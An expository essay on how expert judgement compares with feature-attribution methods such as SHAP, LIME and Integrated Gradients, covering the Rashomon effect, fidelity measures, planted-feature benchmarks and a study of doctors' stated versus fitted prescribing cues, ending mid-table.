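# Which features drive a predictive model: expert judgement compared with explanation methods

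## What drives a prediction, and what an expert can know about it

A predictive model is a rule, usually fitted to past cases by a computer, that takes in a description of a case and returns a prediction. A hospital may use one to estimate a patient's risk of kidney injury over the next two days, and a bank to estimate whether an applicant will repay a loan. The model's features are the items in the description, such as a blood pressure, an age, a word in a document or a region of an image. A feature can also be a property that a person can describe but that no single input holds, such as the redness of a patch of skin. In symbols, the model is a function f, and its prediction from features x₁, x₂, … is f(x₁, x₂, …). Some models are short enough to read, such as a score that adds two points for age over 65 and one for diabetes. Many others combine millions or billions of fitted numbers, and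 reading those numbers does not show which features matter.

People have practical reasons to ask which features drive a prediction. A doctor may want to check that a model's diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence. In the United States, a creditor who refuses a loan must give the applicant the principal reasons. According to *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026), the law requires those reasons to reflect the actual basis of the model's decision. One way to find out is to ask specialists in the field which features matter (expert judgement). Another is to run an explanation method, a procedure that queries or inspects the model itself. Comparing the answers first requires a definition of "matter".

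### Causes, predictors and the features a model uses

People call a feature important when it causes the outcome, when it helps to predict the outcome, or when a particular model uses it. Yellowed fingers help to predict lung cancer because smokers have them, but they don't cause it. Whether a given model uses finger colour depends on how it was built. Here, "predictive value" means how much a feature helps to predict the actual outcome, and "reliance" means how much a given model's output depends on the feature. A feature "drives" a prediction when the model relies on it.

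*Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) defines these meanings precisely by stating when a feature is irrelevant in each sense. A model f does not rely on a feature if changing only that feature never changes the model's output. A feature has no predictive value on its own if the outcome is statistically independent of it, and it adds none to the other features if the outcome is independent of it given those features. It has no causal effect if intervening to change it leaves the distribution of outcomes unchanged.

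Even the two versions of predictive value can differ for the same feature. For example, if two fair coins are tossed and the outcome is 1 when they land on different sides, knowing how one coin landed doesn't help predict the outcome unless the other is also known, in which case the outcome is certain.

Raskutti and colleagues also prove that the meanings coincide under certain conditions. Reliance agrees with added predictive value if, among other conditions, the model reproduces the outcome exactly and the other features never fully determine the one in question. Causal effect agrees with predictive value on its own if the feature is assigned at random. Hospital records rarely come close to either case, because outcomes are noisy, measurements overlap, and features such as blood pressure are not assigned at random.

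Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, complain that work on explanation methods often conflates auditing a model with using it to learn about the world. *Marginal Contribution Feature Importance* (2020) makes a similar distinction between "model" and "natural" scenarios, and warns that a score suited to the first may not suit the second.

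Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, illustrate the difference with a linear model of five-year mortality. They fitted it to data on 25,535 people from a US health survey, using age, income, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference. They left out body mass index, so the model could not rely on it directly. They then computed SHAP values, which divide a prediction among the features, in two ways. Body mass index received exactly zero credit when the calculation broke the correlations between features, but some credit when it followed them.

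The two versions answer different questions. On loan data, Chen and colleagues reset each applicant's top-ranked features to their average values, and the predicted risk of default fell much further when the ranking came from the version that breaks correlations. An applicant who wants to know what the bank's model did needs that version. In a simulation where drug response depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, the version that follows correlations recovered more of the true genes, which is what a biologist looking for genes to test needs.

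### Two blood pressure readings

Expert knowledge of the world may not settle what a model relies on. Suppose, for example, that a nurse takes each patient's blood pressure twice in one visit. Such readings resemble each other closely. *The effect of the first office blood pressure reading* (Oladipo and Ayoade, 2012) found correlations of 0.86 to 1.00 between values that included the first reading and values that excluded it. But the readings are not interchangeable for every patient. *How Should We Measure and Deal with Office Blood Pressure in 2021?* reports that only 45% of first systolic readings fell within 5 mmHg of the mean of the next three.

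Suppose the hospital wants to predict some later measure of heart damage, and each reading has a correlation of 0.5 with it. All three quantities are scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. Model A predicts 0.5 times the first reading and ignores the second. Model B predicts 0.5 times the second reading and ignores the first. Each has an average squared error of 1 − 0.5² = 0.75, so the two are equally accurate. This holds for any two readings that predict the outcome equally well, even if they are not identical.

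*All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) defines "model reliance", which can measure the difference between the two models. Scrambling a feature gives each patient a value from another patient, so the feature keeps its usual range but loses all connection with the outcome. Model reliance is the model's expected error after scrambling divided by its expected error before. A value of 1 means no reliance, and a value of 2 means that the error doubles. For model A, scrambling the first reading raises the error from 0.75 to 1.25, a reliance of about 1.67, while scrambling the second changes nothing. Model B has the same results with the two readings swapped.

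| Question about the first reading | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Does the recorded number cause heart damage? | No | No |
| Does it help to predict heart damage? | Yes | Yes |
| Does the model rely on it? | Yes (1.67) | No (1.00) |

Even a cardiologist who knew exactly how pressure injures the heart, and how well each reading predicts the damage in these patients, could not tell from that knowledge which reading a model uses. The patients are the same for both models, so she would give the same answer for both, and studying the patients further would not help. If she said the first reading matters, she would be right about model A and wrong about model B. If she said both matter equally, she would be wrong about both models, because each ignores one reading. The difference matters if the clinic stops taking the first reading or the cuff gives a faulty value on the first inflation,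 because model A then fails while model B works as before.

If someone had counted the two readings as one feature and asked her whether blood pressure matters, "yes" would have been right for both models. How finely a study divides the features therefore affects how accurate its experts can be.

In this example, analysts also can't tell whether a model relies on a feature by removing it, refitting the model and seeing whether accuracy drops, as many would try to do. Without the first reading, the fitting procedure can return model B, which has the same error as model A, so the first reading looks dispensable even though model A uses nothing else. This measure, which Fisher and colleagues call "algorithm reliance", compares two models and does not measure how much either one relies on the feature.

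### The Rashomon effect

Equally accurate models that rely on different features also occur outside invented examples. In *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*, the statistician Leo Breiman (2001) called this the Rashomon effect, after the Japanese film in which four witnesses give different accounts of one incident. His simplest case is choosing five of 30 variables for a linear equation. There are about 140,000 choices, and usually many of them come within 1% of the lowest error. He printed three such equations as an illustration, and only one variable appears in more than one of them. He also trained a small neural network 100 times on simple data, changing only the random starting weights. The runs reached 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error, each giving a different picture of the data.

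A hospital example in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) has the same structure on a much larger scale. The researchers trained 15 neural networks, using three designs with five random starting points each, to predict acute kidney injury from the records of 703,782 US veterans. The networks scored within a narrow range on a standard accuracy measure, from 34.59 to 36.61.

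The researchers then altered the test records in ways that should matter little to a model of the kidney. They shifted the time of day of every entry, and in a further test they also deleted blood tests with no direct bearing on the diagnosis. Staff usually measure creatinine, the blood marker for kidney function, in a routine morning panel and order extra tests at other hours for patients who need closer watching, so time of day can indicate how concerned they are about a patient. After the changes, accuracy fell and the networks differed more from one another. Two networks that differed only in their random starting point responded very differently, and most of their flipped decisions were at different patient-timepoints. The researchers admit that the test is imperfect, because kidney function does vary over the day and the deleted tests hold some information about the patient. Even so,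 no kidney specialist could have said from medical knowledge which of the two networks relied more on time of day.

Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, argues that many models do about equally well when data are noisy, meaning that the same description can go with different outcomes, as in most medical and criminal-justice data. She expects this to happen less where the input determines the label, as when a picture plainly contains a chair. Noise does not seem to be necessary, however, since overlapping features were enough in *AttributionLab* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023). A network was trained on artificial images in which objects at the centre and at the edge both affected the label, and it reached 100% accuracy on its training data using only the objects at the edge. Genetic data have a great deal of overlap, and *Same Accuracy, Different Gene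 Panels* (2025) cites earlier work on tumour samples in which classifiers of similar accuracy ranked substantially different genes at the top.

Expert knowledge can still help despite this effect, and Fisher and colleagues offer a way to tell when it should. They consider every model in a class whose error is close to that of a benchmark model, and find the lowest and highest reliance on a feature among them. They call this range "model class reliance". If the lowest value is large, every accurate model in the class must rely on the feature, so an expert who knows its predictive value can safely say that an accurate model from the class relies on it, even if she has never seen that model. If the highest value is near 1, meaning almost no reliance, she can safely dismiss the feature. Otherwise she has to guess, because accurate models differ in how much they rely on the feature and she does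 not know which one was built.

They applied the idea to COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. They did not have the formula, so they studied models that reproduce its scores fairly well, and concluded that race, sex and stand-ins for them are probably not the dominant factors. This conclusion assumes, as they state openly, that at least one of the substitute models relies on those features to the same degree as COMPAS.

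### What researchers ask experts to do

Studies that set experts beside explanation methods do not all ask for the same thing, and the tasks call on different knowledge.

**Ranking features beforehand.** The expert ranks a list of features by importance without seeing the model. She relies on what training and experience have taught her about causes and predictive value. Her ranking is evidence about the model only to the extent that accurate models must agree on how important each feature is.

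An expert who forecasts outcomes reads individual cases and says what will happen in each. This takes skill in weighing a whole case, including habits of judgement that she may be unable to put into words. Researchers can fit a model to her forecasts to find which features she relied on, and these may differ from her stated ranking. In a variant called forward simulation, a person sees only the input and an explanation, and forecasts the model's output. Success is harder to interpret here, because the person might have made the same forecast without the explanation.

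An expert can compare an image with a version that a program has altered until the model's output changed, and name what differs. A dermatologist, for example, can see that the border of a mole has darkened. This takes careful observation and the right vocabulary, but no opinion about what the model ought to use. Because the program searched for a change that affects this model's output, the two images provide information about the model that medical knowledge cannot. The method is weaker when an alteration changes two things at once, because the expert can name both but cannot tell from the pair alone which one changed the output.

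To judge an explanation, an expert looks at a list of scored features, or at an image with the supposedly important regions marked, and says whether it makes sense. She compares it with the reasons she would accept from a colleague.

### Plausibility and fidelity

Explanations are hard to judge because one can make excellent sense and still be false about the model. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process. Many researchers call faithfulness "fidelity", as the sections below do, but Jacovi and Goldberg use that word more narrowly, for how often an explanation that can itself make predictions makes the same prediction as the model.

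A hypothetical system from the literature shows how an explanation can be plausible without being faithful to the model. A model classifies texts, and a display highlights the words that supposedly mattered. The display highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon trust the displays that look sensible and distrust the others, and their own decisions improve. In a study that measured only users' performance, the explanations would look successful, even though the highlighting is unrelated to how the model reached its output.

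Jacovi and Goldberg conclude from this that human judgement of an explanation's quality should play no part in testing its fidelity. People need an explanation only if they don't already understand the model, and in that case they have nothing to check the explanation against. This argument is hard to refute when people only rate how sensible an explanation looks. Researchers still dispute whether an expert's own rules can ever be used to test explanation methods, and a later section discusses a case from cardiology.

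Zhang and colleagues point out that an explanation can look unreasonable to an expert and still be faithful, because the model may really use the odd feature. If a radiologist rejects an explanation that marks a region at the edge of an X-ray, the explanation may be inaccurate, or it may accurately show that the model wrongly relies on that region. She cannot tell which from her medical knowledge.

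Deciding between those two possibilities requires testing the model, and no single test is generally accepted. Jacovi and Goldberg expected no explanation of a complex model to be perfectly faithful, so they called for grading faithfulness by degree instead of giving a yes or no. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes validating faithfulness as an open problem, because researchers can assess it only through proxies that rest on different assumptions. Shanklin and colleagues show that standard measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

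## How explanation methods score features, and how their fidelity is tested

Most explanation methods change a model's input, run the model again and record how the output changes. They differ in how they change the input, so they can give the same feature of the same model different scores. For example, the model f = 4a + 2bc predicts 6 when a = b = c = 1. Feature a adds 4 regardless of the other two features. Features b and c together add 2, but only when both are present.

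### Shuffling, removing and fitting

Permutation importance scores a feature over a whole dataset. It scrambles the feature as Fisher and colleagues' model reliance does, but takes the difference between the two errors instead of their ratio:

importance of feature j = error with j shuffled − error with nothing shuffled

Suppose a, b and c are independent, each is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the model reproduces the outcome exactly. Shuffling a then raises the average squared error from 0 to 8, while shuffling b or c raises it to 1.

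Permutation importance averages over everyone, so a bank could not use it to explain why the model refused a particular applicant. The simplest method for a single case is to set one feature to a neutral value, called the baseline, and measure how far the prediction falls. With a baseline of zero, removing a lowers the prediction of 6 by 4, and removing b or c lowers it by 2. The three drops add up to 8, more than the whole prediction, because b and c contribute 2 jointly and removing either one eliminates that contribution.

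Removing a feature to measure its importance can also give it too little credit. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a model that needs only one of two features, applied to a case where both are present. Removing either one alone does not change the prediction, so whichever feature the analyst removes first looks useless.

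LIME, a method from 2016, changes several features at once. The analyst generates altered copies of the case, runs the model on each, and gives more weight to the copies that are closer to the original. She then fits a linear equation to the model's outputs by choosing the coefficients w that minimise

Σᵢ πᵢ · [f(zᵢ) − w₀ − Σⱼ wⱼzᵢⱼ]²

where zᵢ is an altered copy and πᵢ is its weight. Most versions also penalise large coefficients. The coefficient wⱼ is the score of feature j.

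The scores depend on which copies count as close. In the example, if all eight combinations of zeros and ones have equal weight, the best linear equation gives a, b and c scores of 4, 1 and 1. If only the original and the three copies with a single feature removed have weight, the scores are 4, 2 and 2.

### Shapley values and SHAP

Lloyd Shapley devised Shapley values in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. When they are used to explain a model, the features are the players and the prediction is divided among them. The analyst starts with every feature at its baseline value, switches the features to their actual values one at a time, and records how much each switch changes the prediction. A feature's Shapley value is the average change it produces across all possible orders.

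In the example, the baseline sets all features to zero. Switching a on always adds 4. Switching b on adds 2 if c is already on and nothing otherwise. Since c comes before b in half the orders, b's score is 1, and c's score is also 1 by the same reasoning. The scores 4, 1 and 1 add up to the prediction of 6.

The general formula for n features is

φⱼ = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)]

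The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out j, and v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S have their actual values. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before j. The scores add up to the prediction minus the baseline output, a property called completeness.

Shapley values explain the difference between the model's output for a case and its output for a baseline, so a different baseline gives different scores. If the baseline is a = 0 and b = c = 1, the baseline output is 2, and the Shapley values for a, b and c are 4, 0 and 0. Features b and c have the same values in the baseline as in the case, so they cannot account for any of the difference, even though the model uses both.

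The choice of baseline determines which reasons an applicant is given for being refused a loan. Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure from researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo, who used Shapley values to pick those reasons. In their illustration, the baseline was an applicant with a favourable value, at the 75th percentile, on every feature. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a baseline close to the approval threshold, because a refusal notice should tell applicants where they fell short of qualifying.

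When features act together, Shapley values can understate how much correcting one of them would change the score. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently. Shapley values split the joint effect into 2 and 2, so a notice with room for two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either half of the combination would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either listed reason. If the lender had recorded the applicant's credit use wrongly, the notice would not prompt her to check it. Ranking reasons by how much the score falls when each is removed alone would fix this case, but would fail when either of two problems is enough to trigger the whole penalty.

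Exact calculation soon requires a lot of computation, since 20 features give more than a million sets S. Most methods in the SHAP family, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, approximate the values, for instance by sampling some of the sets. SHAP usually replaces the single baseline with an average over many background cases.

### Features that go together

Averaging over background cases requires a choice of values for the missing features. Suppose the model is f = a, and it ignores a second feature, b, which is an exact copy of a. Since a is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the average prediction is 0.5. When a = b = 1, the prediction is 1, so the explanation has to divide the difference of 0.5 between a and b.

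One option is to draw the missing features independently of the known ones. Revealing that b = 1 then gives no information about a, so the expected prediction stays at 0.5. Since revealing b never changes the expected prediction, the Shapley values are 0.5 for a and 0 for b. The other option is to draw the missing features from cases that match the known ones. Since b = 1 implies a = 1, revealing b raises the expected prediction from 0.5 to 1, just as revealing a does. Whichever feature is revealed first accounts for the whole increase, so averaging over both orders gives each a Shapley value of 0.25.

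Chen and colleagues, who found the same split in a mortality model, call the independent version "true to the model" and the correlated version "true to the data". Only the independent version measures how much the model relies on a feature, but it runs the model on impossible cases, such as a = 1 with b = 0, where a complicated model may behave in ways that never matter in practice. The correlated version avoids such cases, but *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites two earlier papers in which it gave large scores to completely irrelevant features.

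An expert's ranking tends to resemble the correlated version, which is true to the data. She has learned from cases in which a and b always appear together, so she can infer as much from b as from a and has no reason to rank one above the other. The match is inexact because the correlated version divides credit according to what the features indicate about the model's output, while she is thinking about the actual outcome. Still, when features overlap, her ranking may be closer to the correlated version even though the independent version describes the model more accurately.

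### Gradient methods

For models such as neural networks, software can calculate how fast the output changes as each feature changes. This rate is the gradient, ∂f/∂xⱼ. In the example, the gradient for a is 4, the gradient for b is 2c and the gradient for c is 2b, which gives 4, 2 and 2 at a = b = c = 1. A common variant, Input×Gradient, multiplies each gradient by the feature's value:

score of feature j = xⱼ · ∂f/∂xⱼ

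A gradient describes only the effect of very small changes in a feature. Suppose a risk score f rises with a dose x up to x = 1 and then stays level, so that f = min(x, 1). For a patient with x = 2, the gradient is zero, although setting the dose to zero would lower the score by 1.

Integrated Gradients deals with this by averaging the gradient along a straight line from a baseline x′ to the actual case x:

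IGⱼ = (xⱼ − x′ⱼ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xⱼ(x′ + t(x − x′)) dt

With a baseline of zero, the patient's dose now scores 1. In the example, the gradient for b rises steadily from 0 to 2 along the line, so b scores 1. So does c, and the scores are again 4, 1 and 1. Integrated Gradients is complete in the same sense as Shapley values, and it also depends on the baseline.

On images, these scores can be shown as a heat map, with each pixel coloured by its score. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over many noisy copies of an image to get a cleaner map. Zhou and colleagues remark that nobody has shown that a correct map should be smooth. Grad-CAM makes a coarser map from activity inside the network and stretches it to the size of the image, which blurs it.

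### When methods disagree

| Method applied to f = 4a + 2bc | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance, under the assumptions above | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Removing one feature at a time, zero baseline | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| LIME, all eight combinations weighted equally | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley values, zero baseline | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley values, baseline a = 0, b = c = 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient | 4 | 2 | 2 |
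| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 4 | 1 | 1 |

Every row is a correct calculation. Feature a ranks first in all of them, but depending on the row, b and c matter half as much as a, a quarter as much or not at all. In larger models, the order of the features can change too. Krishna and others named this the disagreement problem, and Zhang and colleagues, citing their work, note that it is then unclear which explanation to trust.

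Katakam (2026) argues in *AGOP-IxG* that scoring explanation methods by how well they agree with each other is circular, because it rewards agreement even when the methods are wrong about the model.

Rankings can also differ because the models differ. *Logistic regression withstands comparison with machine learning for thyroid nodule malignancy risk* (Fernández Alba, Carral San Laureano and colleagues, 2026) compares several models trained on the same clinical features from 432 thyroid patients. A logistic regression and two tree-based models were about equally accurate on later patients. The tree-based models' SHAP rankings correlated at 0.71 and 0.77 with the ranking of the regression's coefficients. The rankings could differ because the models differ, because SHAP values differ from coefficients, or both.

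### Measures of fidelity

Measures of fidelity compare what an explanation implies about the model with what the model does when the input changes. Let s(x) be the model's score for the prediction under study. Infidelity treats an explanation as a forecast of how s will change. The analyst subtracts an amount I from the features, multiplies each feature's amount by its score φ to get the predicted change, and compares that with the actual change:

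infidelity = average of [φ · I − (s(x) − s(x − I))]²

Lower is better. The next two measures use only the set K of features that the explanation names as most important:

sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only K kept)

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x with K removed)

A faithful explanation has a low sufficiency value, because the features it names support the prediction almost on their own, and a high comprehensiveness value, because the prediction weakens sharply without them.

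Shanklin and colleagues use a model with four features to prove that these measures can contradict one another. The model's score is 20 when all four features are present, and removing features 1 to 4 one at a time lowers it by 12, 3, 2 and 1 respectively. They compare three explanations of this prediction, and for each explanation K is the set of its two highest-scoring features.

| Explanation (scores for features 1–4) | K | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
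|---|---|---|---|---|
| P: 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1, 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| Q: 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2, 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| R: 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3, 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

A different explanation scores best on each measure. Explanation P exactly matches the drop in score from removing each of the four features alone, so its infidelity is zero. But features 1 and 2 add little without the others. Keeping only those two leaves a score of 1, while keeping only features 2 and 3 leaves 7. Removing features 3 and 4 therefore lowers the score most, which favours R. The model behaves normally in that adding a feature never lowers its score.

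Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is an incomplete requirement until someone specifies what the explanation is meant to show. "These features are enough for the prediction" and "the prediction depends on these features" are different claims, and one can be true while the other is false. They think the claim to test should depend on the explanation's purpose. This is convincing for their example, where all three measures compute exactly what they are defined to compute. A good fidelity score therefore shows little unless the paper reporting it states which measure was used and why.

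Measures that delete features can also create inputs unlike anything in the training data, such as a photograph with blacked-out patches. The output may then change because the input is odd rather than because the missing patch mattered. One remedy is to delete the top-ranked features from all the data and train a new model. In theory, accuracy should fall fastest when the ranking is right, but the new model can switch to overlapping features, as with the two blood pressure readings. When Katakam did this with census data on income, removing the top 5–10% of features raised accuracy from 81.5% to about 82% for four of five methods. The five methods were almost indistinguishable by this test on both the census data and credit card data.

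### Tests with planted features

Researchers can avoid the need for such measures by planting a ground truth, so that they know in advance what the model uses. Some use experts' annotations as the answer key instead, which works only if the model follows the experts' rules. Zhou and colleagues ran an influential early test with a planted ground truth. They collected photographs of easily confused bird species and randomly assigned each photograph one of two labels. They then altered part of every image that had one of the labels, by adding a watermark or by blurring, brightening, recolouring or adding noise. Because the birds themselves gave no information about the label, a network that predicts the labels well must be using the alteration.

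For networks with over 95% accuracy, almost all of the attribution should therefore fall inside the altered region. Zhou and colleagues measured the share

Σ |sᵢ| inside the region / Σ |sᵢ| over the whole image

where sᵢ is the score of pixel i. They counted the region in unaltered images too, since a network can use the absence of a watermark as evidence. None of the five methods they tested, which included SHAP, LIME and plain gradients, consistently came near 100%. SHAP did best, with an average of 69% when the region covered 40% of the image. The methods often found a watermark when it was there and missed the region when it was absent, so a heat map could mislead people about why the network gave the negative label. Making the alterations fainter did not generally change the scores, but SHAP did worse on faint watermarks, which are the kind that people most need help to notice.

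They also tested attention weights, the numbers that set how much each word contributes to some language models' internal summary of a text. They randomly labelled beer reviews as positive or negative, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative. The model exceeded 97% accuracy, which it could only do by using the articles. Yet articles, which made up 7.9% of the words, received 8.6% of the attention, barely more than they would have received if attention had been spread evenly.

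Random labels force a network to use the planted feature, but in many other tests researchers plant a pattern and assume that the network learned it. AttributionLab demonstrates this problem with the network that ignored the objects at the centre of its images. To avoid it, Zhang and colleagues built a 17-layer network and set its weights by hand. This second network detects certain colours, counts the pixels of each and reports the most common one. Every pixel in a coloured patch therefore matters equally, and the background does not matter.

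The test compared each method's scores with this known answer using the F₁-score, which combines the share of the attribution that falls on relevant pixels with the share of relevant pixels that the method finds. A method needed 0.5 to pass. Integrated Gradients failed with the customary black baseline and passed when the baseline was the image's true background, a very dark grey. Its formula gives no credit to a pixel that matches the baseline, but every background pixel differs from a black baseline and can receive credit. LIME, which scores groups of pixels together, passed or failed depending on the program that drew the groups. A version of SHAP for neural networks found the relevant pixels but often failed to distinguish those that counted for the answer from those that counted against it.

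Failing this test is stronger evidence against a method than passing is in its favour. A method that fails on a simple network with a known answer can fail elsewhere, but one that passes may still fail on a trained network because, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, a hand-built colour counter does not behave like a trained network in every respect.

The researchers also used the same network to check the fidelity measures. They added a part that gives unpredictable outputs when it meets unfamiliar colours, to imitate how a trained network responds to altered images. They then ranked the explanation methods by the known answer and by three measures that alter pixels. For a measure called Insertion, which restores pixels to an image in order of importance, the correlation with the known-answer ranking was 0.42 without the unpredictable part and 0.02 with it. For Deletion, which removes pixels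 in that order, the correlation fell from 0.61 to 0.47. A measure can therefore rank methods poorly even when every calculation is correct.

Katakam's benchmark uses planted features in tables of numbers, which are closer to hospital and credit data. He generated three artificial tasks with 20 features each, of which only five or six affected the outcome, and trained a neural network on each task. The table gives the average rank correlation between each method's scores and the intended scores, followed by the share of credit the method gave to the irrelevant features. AGOP-IxG is Katakam's own method, a version of Input×Gradient that first filters the gradient using patterns from the training data.

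| Method | Linear task | Non-linear task | Interaction task |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 0.71 / 7% | 0.52 / 24% | 0.53 / 40% |
| SHAP | 0.64 / 16% | 0.51 / 41% | 0.47 / 50% |
| LIME | 0.70 / 17% | 0.36 / 62% | 0.23 / 63% |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.56 / 25% | 0.40 / 45% | 0.43 / 53% |
| Input×Gradient | 0.52 / 30% | 0.40 / 46% | 0.43 / 54% |

LIME fits a linear equation, so it does well when the task is linear and poorly when features interact. On the interaction task, LIME gave 63% of the credit to the 14 of 20 features that were irrelevant, not much less than the 70% they would have received from an even split.

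These figures may understate the fidelity of the standard methods, because the intended scores come from the rule that generated the data and the trained network may have learned something else. On the non-linear and interaction tasks, the networks fitted their noisy training data perfectly but were right on only about 85% of new cases, so they may well have picked up some irrelevant features. A method that credits those features could be describing the network accurately. For these two tasks, Katakam also calculated the intended scores by applying Input×Gradient to the rule. As 4a + 2bc shows, Input×Gradient and Shapley values can differ even when both are exact, so a perfect Shapley calculation could receive a lower fidelity score. The benchmark provides stronger evidence that the methods diverge when features interact than that any one of them is best.

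### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Bilodeau and colleagues ask whether anyone could reliably infer a model's behaviour from these scores. Their theorem covers methods that are both complete and "linear", such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function.

A user wants to decide between two claims about the model near a given case, for instance that raising a feature would raise the output or that it would lower it. She sees only the scores. Sensitivity and specificity are her chances of being right when one claim or the other is true, each taken for the model that is hardest for her. The theorem states that

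sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so by this measure she can do no better than guess. The theorem assumes that the model could be any function in a rich class, such as those that ordinary neural networks can represent, and that the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood she cares about.

Models that behave differently near a case can give a feature the same score, as an example with one feature shows. Take the case x = 1 and the baseline x = 0. Completeness requires the feature's score to be f(1) − f(0). The first model is f = 1 − |2x − 1|, which rises from 0 to 1 at the halfway point and then falls back to 0. The second model is its negative, and the third always returns 0. The feature's score is zero in all three, but near x = 1 the first model's output is falling, the second's is rising and the third's is flat. Bilodeau and colleagues show that,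 for any two behaviours the user wants to tell apart, a rich class of models always contains a pair that differ in this way but give the same score.

A score of zero therefore doesn't show that the model ignores a feature, and a positive score doesn't show that raising the feature would raise the output. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of cancer trials that nonetheless concluded from near-zero Shapley values that an eligibility rule had no effect on the trial's survival result.

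The theorem does not show that the scores are wrong as a way to divide the difference between a prediction and a baseline among the features. It does not apply to models known to be linear, whose behaviour the standard methods recover exactly. It also does not cover plain gradients, which perfectly indicate whether the output is sensitive to sufficiently small changes in a feature. Because the theorem concerns the hardest models in a class, it leaves open whether the networks people train in practice are as hard to explain.

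Bilodeau and colleagues tested that last possibility with ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. They used each method to judge whether raising a feature would increase the output more than lowering it, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. They then compared these judgements with the true answers, which they got by running the network on altered copies of each case. SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but every method was near chance on images. The image tests treated single pixels as features, so they are weaker evidence about whether a heat map can pick out a whole region.

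Bilodeau and colleagues propose testing the model directly instead. To find out whether a feature matters near a case, the analyst tries many values of it and looks at the outputs. If the model's output cannot change too abruptly, they can calculate how many runs this takes. In their example, the analyst wants to know whether changing ten pixels by up to 5% can move the output by more than 1%. About 20,000 runs would detect such an effect over 90% of the time, with no false alarms. By the same formula, a single feature would need only five runs. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features, so this works only when someone already suspects a particular few. Methods that search for an influential change, including those that produce counterfactual images, need far fewer runs, but Bilodeau and colleagues found no proof of which questions these methods can reliably answer.

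## Doctors asked which cues drive their own judgements

An expert should find it easiest to say what drives a prediction when the prediction is her own. Psychologists test this with judgement analysis. They fit a predictive model to one person's decisions and compare its weights with the weights the person says she used. They usually call a feature a cue, and they call a person's set of weights her policy.

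### How judgement analysis works

The researcher prepares many case descriptions that vary in the same few cues, and the expert gives each case a rating, such as how likely she would be to treat the patient. The researcher then fits a linear equation to the ratings:

predicted rating = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₙzₙ

Here zⱼ is the value of cue j, and the fitted weights w are those that bring the predicted ratings closest to the actual ones. If the researcher first rescales the ratings and every cue to have mean 0 and variance 1, the weights are comparable. A weight of 0.4 then means that raising a cue by one standard deviation raises the predicted rating by 0.4 standard deviations. Finally, the expert says how much each cue influenced her, which gives the stated weights.

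LIME concentrates on cases close to a particular one, whereas judgement analysis does not. Its equation describes how the expert's decisions vary with the cues. Harries (1995) explains in *Judgement Analysis of Patient Management* that the equation does not describe the mental steps behind those decisions.

### Prescribing for high cholesterol

Evans, Harries and colleagues (1995), in *General practitioners' tacit and stated policies*, applied the technique to 35 family doctors in and around Plymouth, England. Each doctor read descriptions of 130 imaginary patients with raised cholesterol on a portable computer, and clicked on a line from 0% to 100% to show how likely they were to prescribe a cholesterol-lowering drug. Each description gave 13 cues, including the cholesterol level, age, smoking, diabetes, family history of heart disease and the patient's attitude to treatment. The researchers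 generated the values at random and kept the correlation between any two cues below 0.20.

Afterwards, a researcher went through the list of cues with each doctor. She asked which end of each cue's range had made them more likely to prescribe and, on a scale from 0 to 10, how much the cue had affected their decisions. The study collected usable decisions from 33 doctors and stated weights from 34. The table shows results for six cues that most doctors said made them more likely to prescribe.

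| Cue | Doctors who said it favoured prescribing (of 34) | Median stated weight (maximum 10) | Doctors with a significant positive fitted weight (of 33) | Mean fitted weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cholesterol level | 34 | 9 | 31 | 0.38 |
| Diabetes | 28 | 7 | 20 | 0.15 |
| Patient's attitude to treatment | 27 | 6 | 16 | 0.17 |
| Family history of heart disease | 31 | 7 | 7 | 0.06 |
| Evidence of hardened arteries | 28 | 6 | 6 | 0.09 |
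| High blood pressure | 27 | 6 | 7 | 0.06 |

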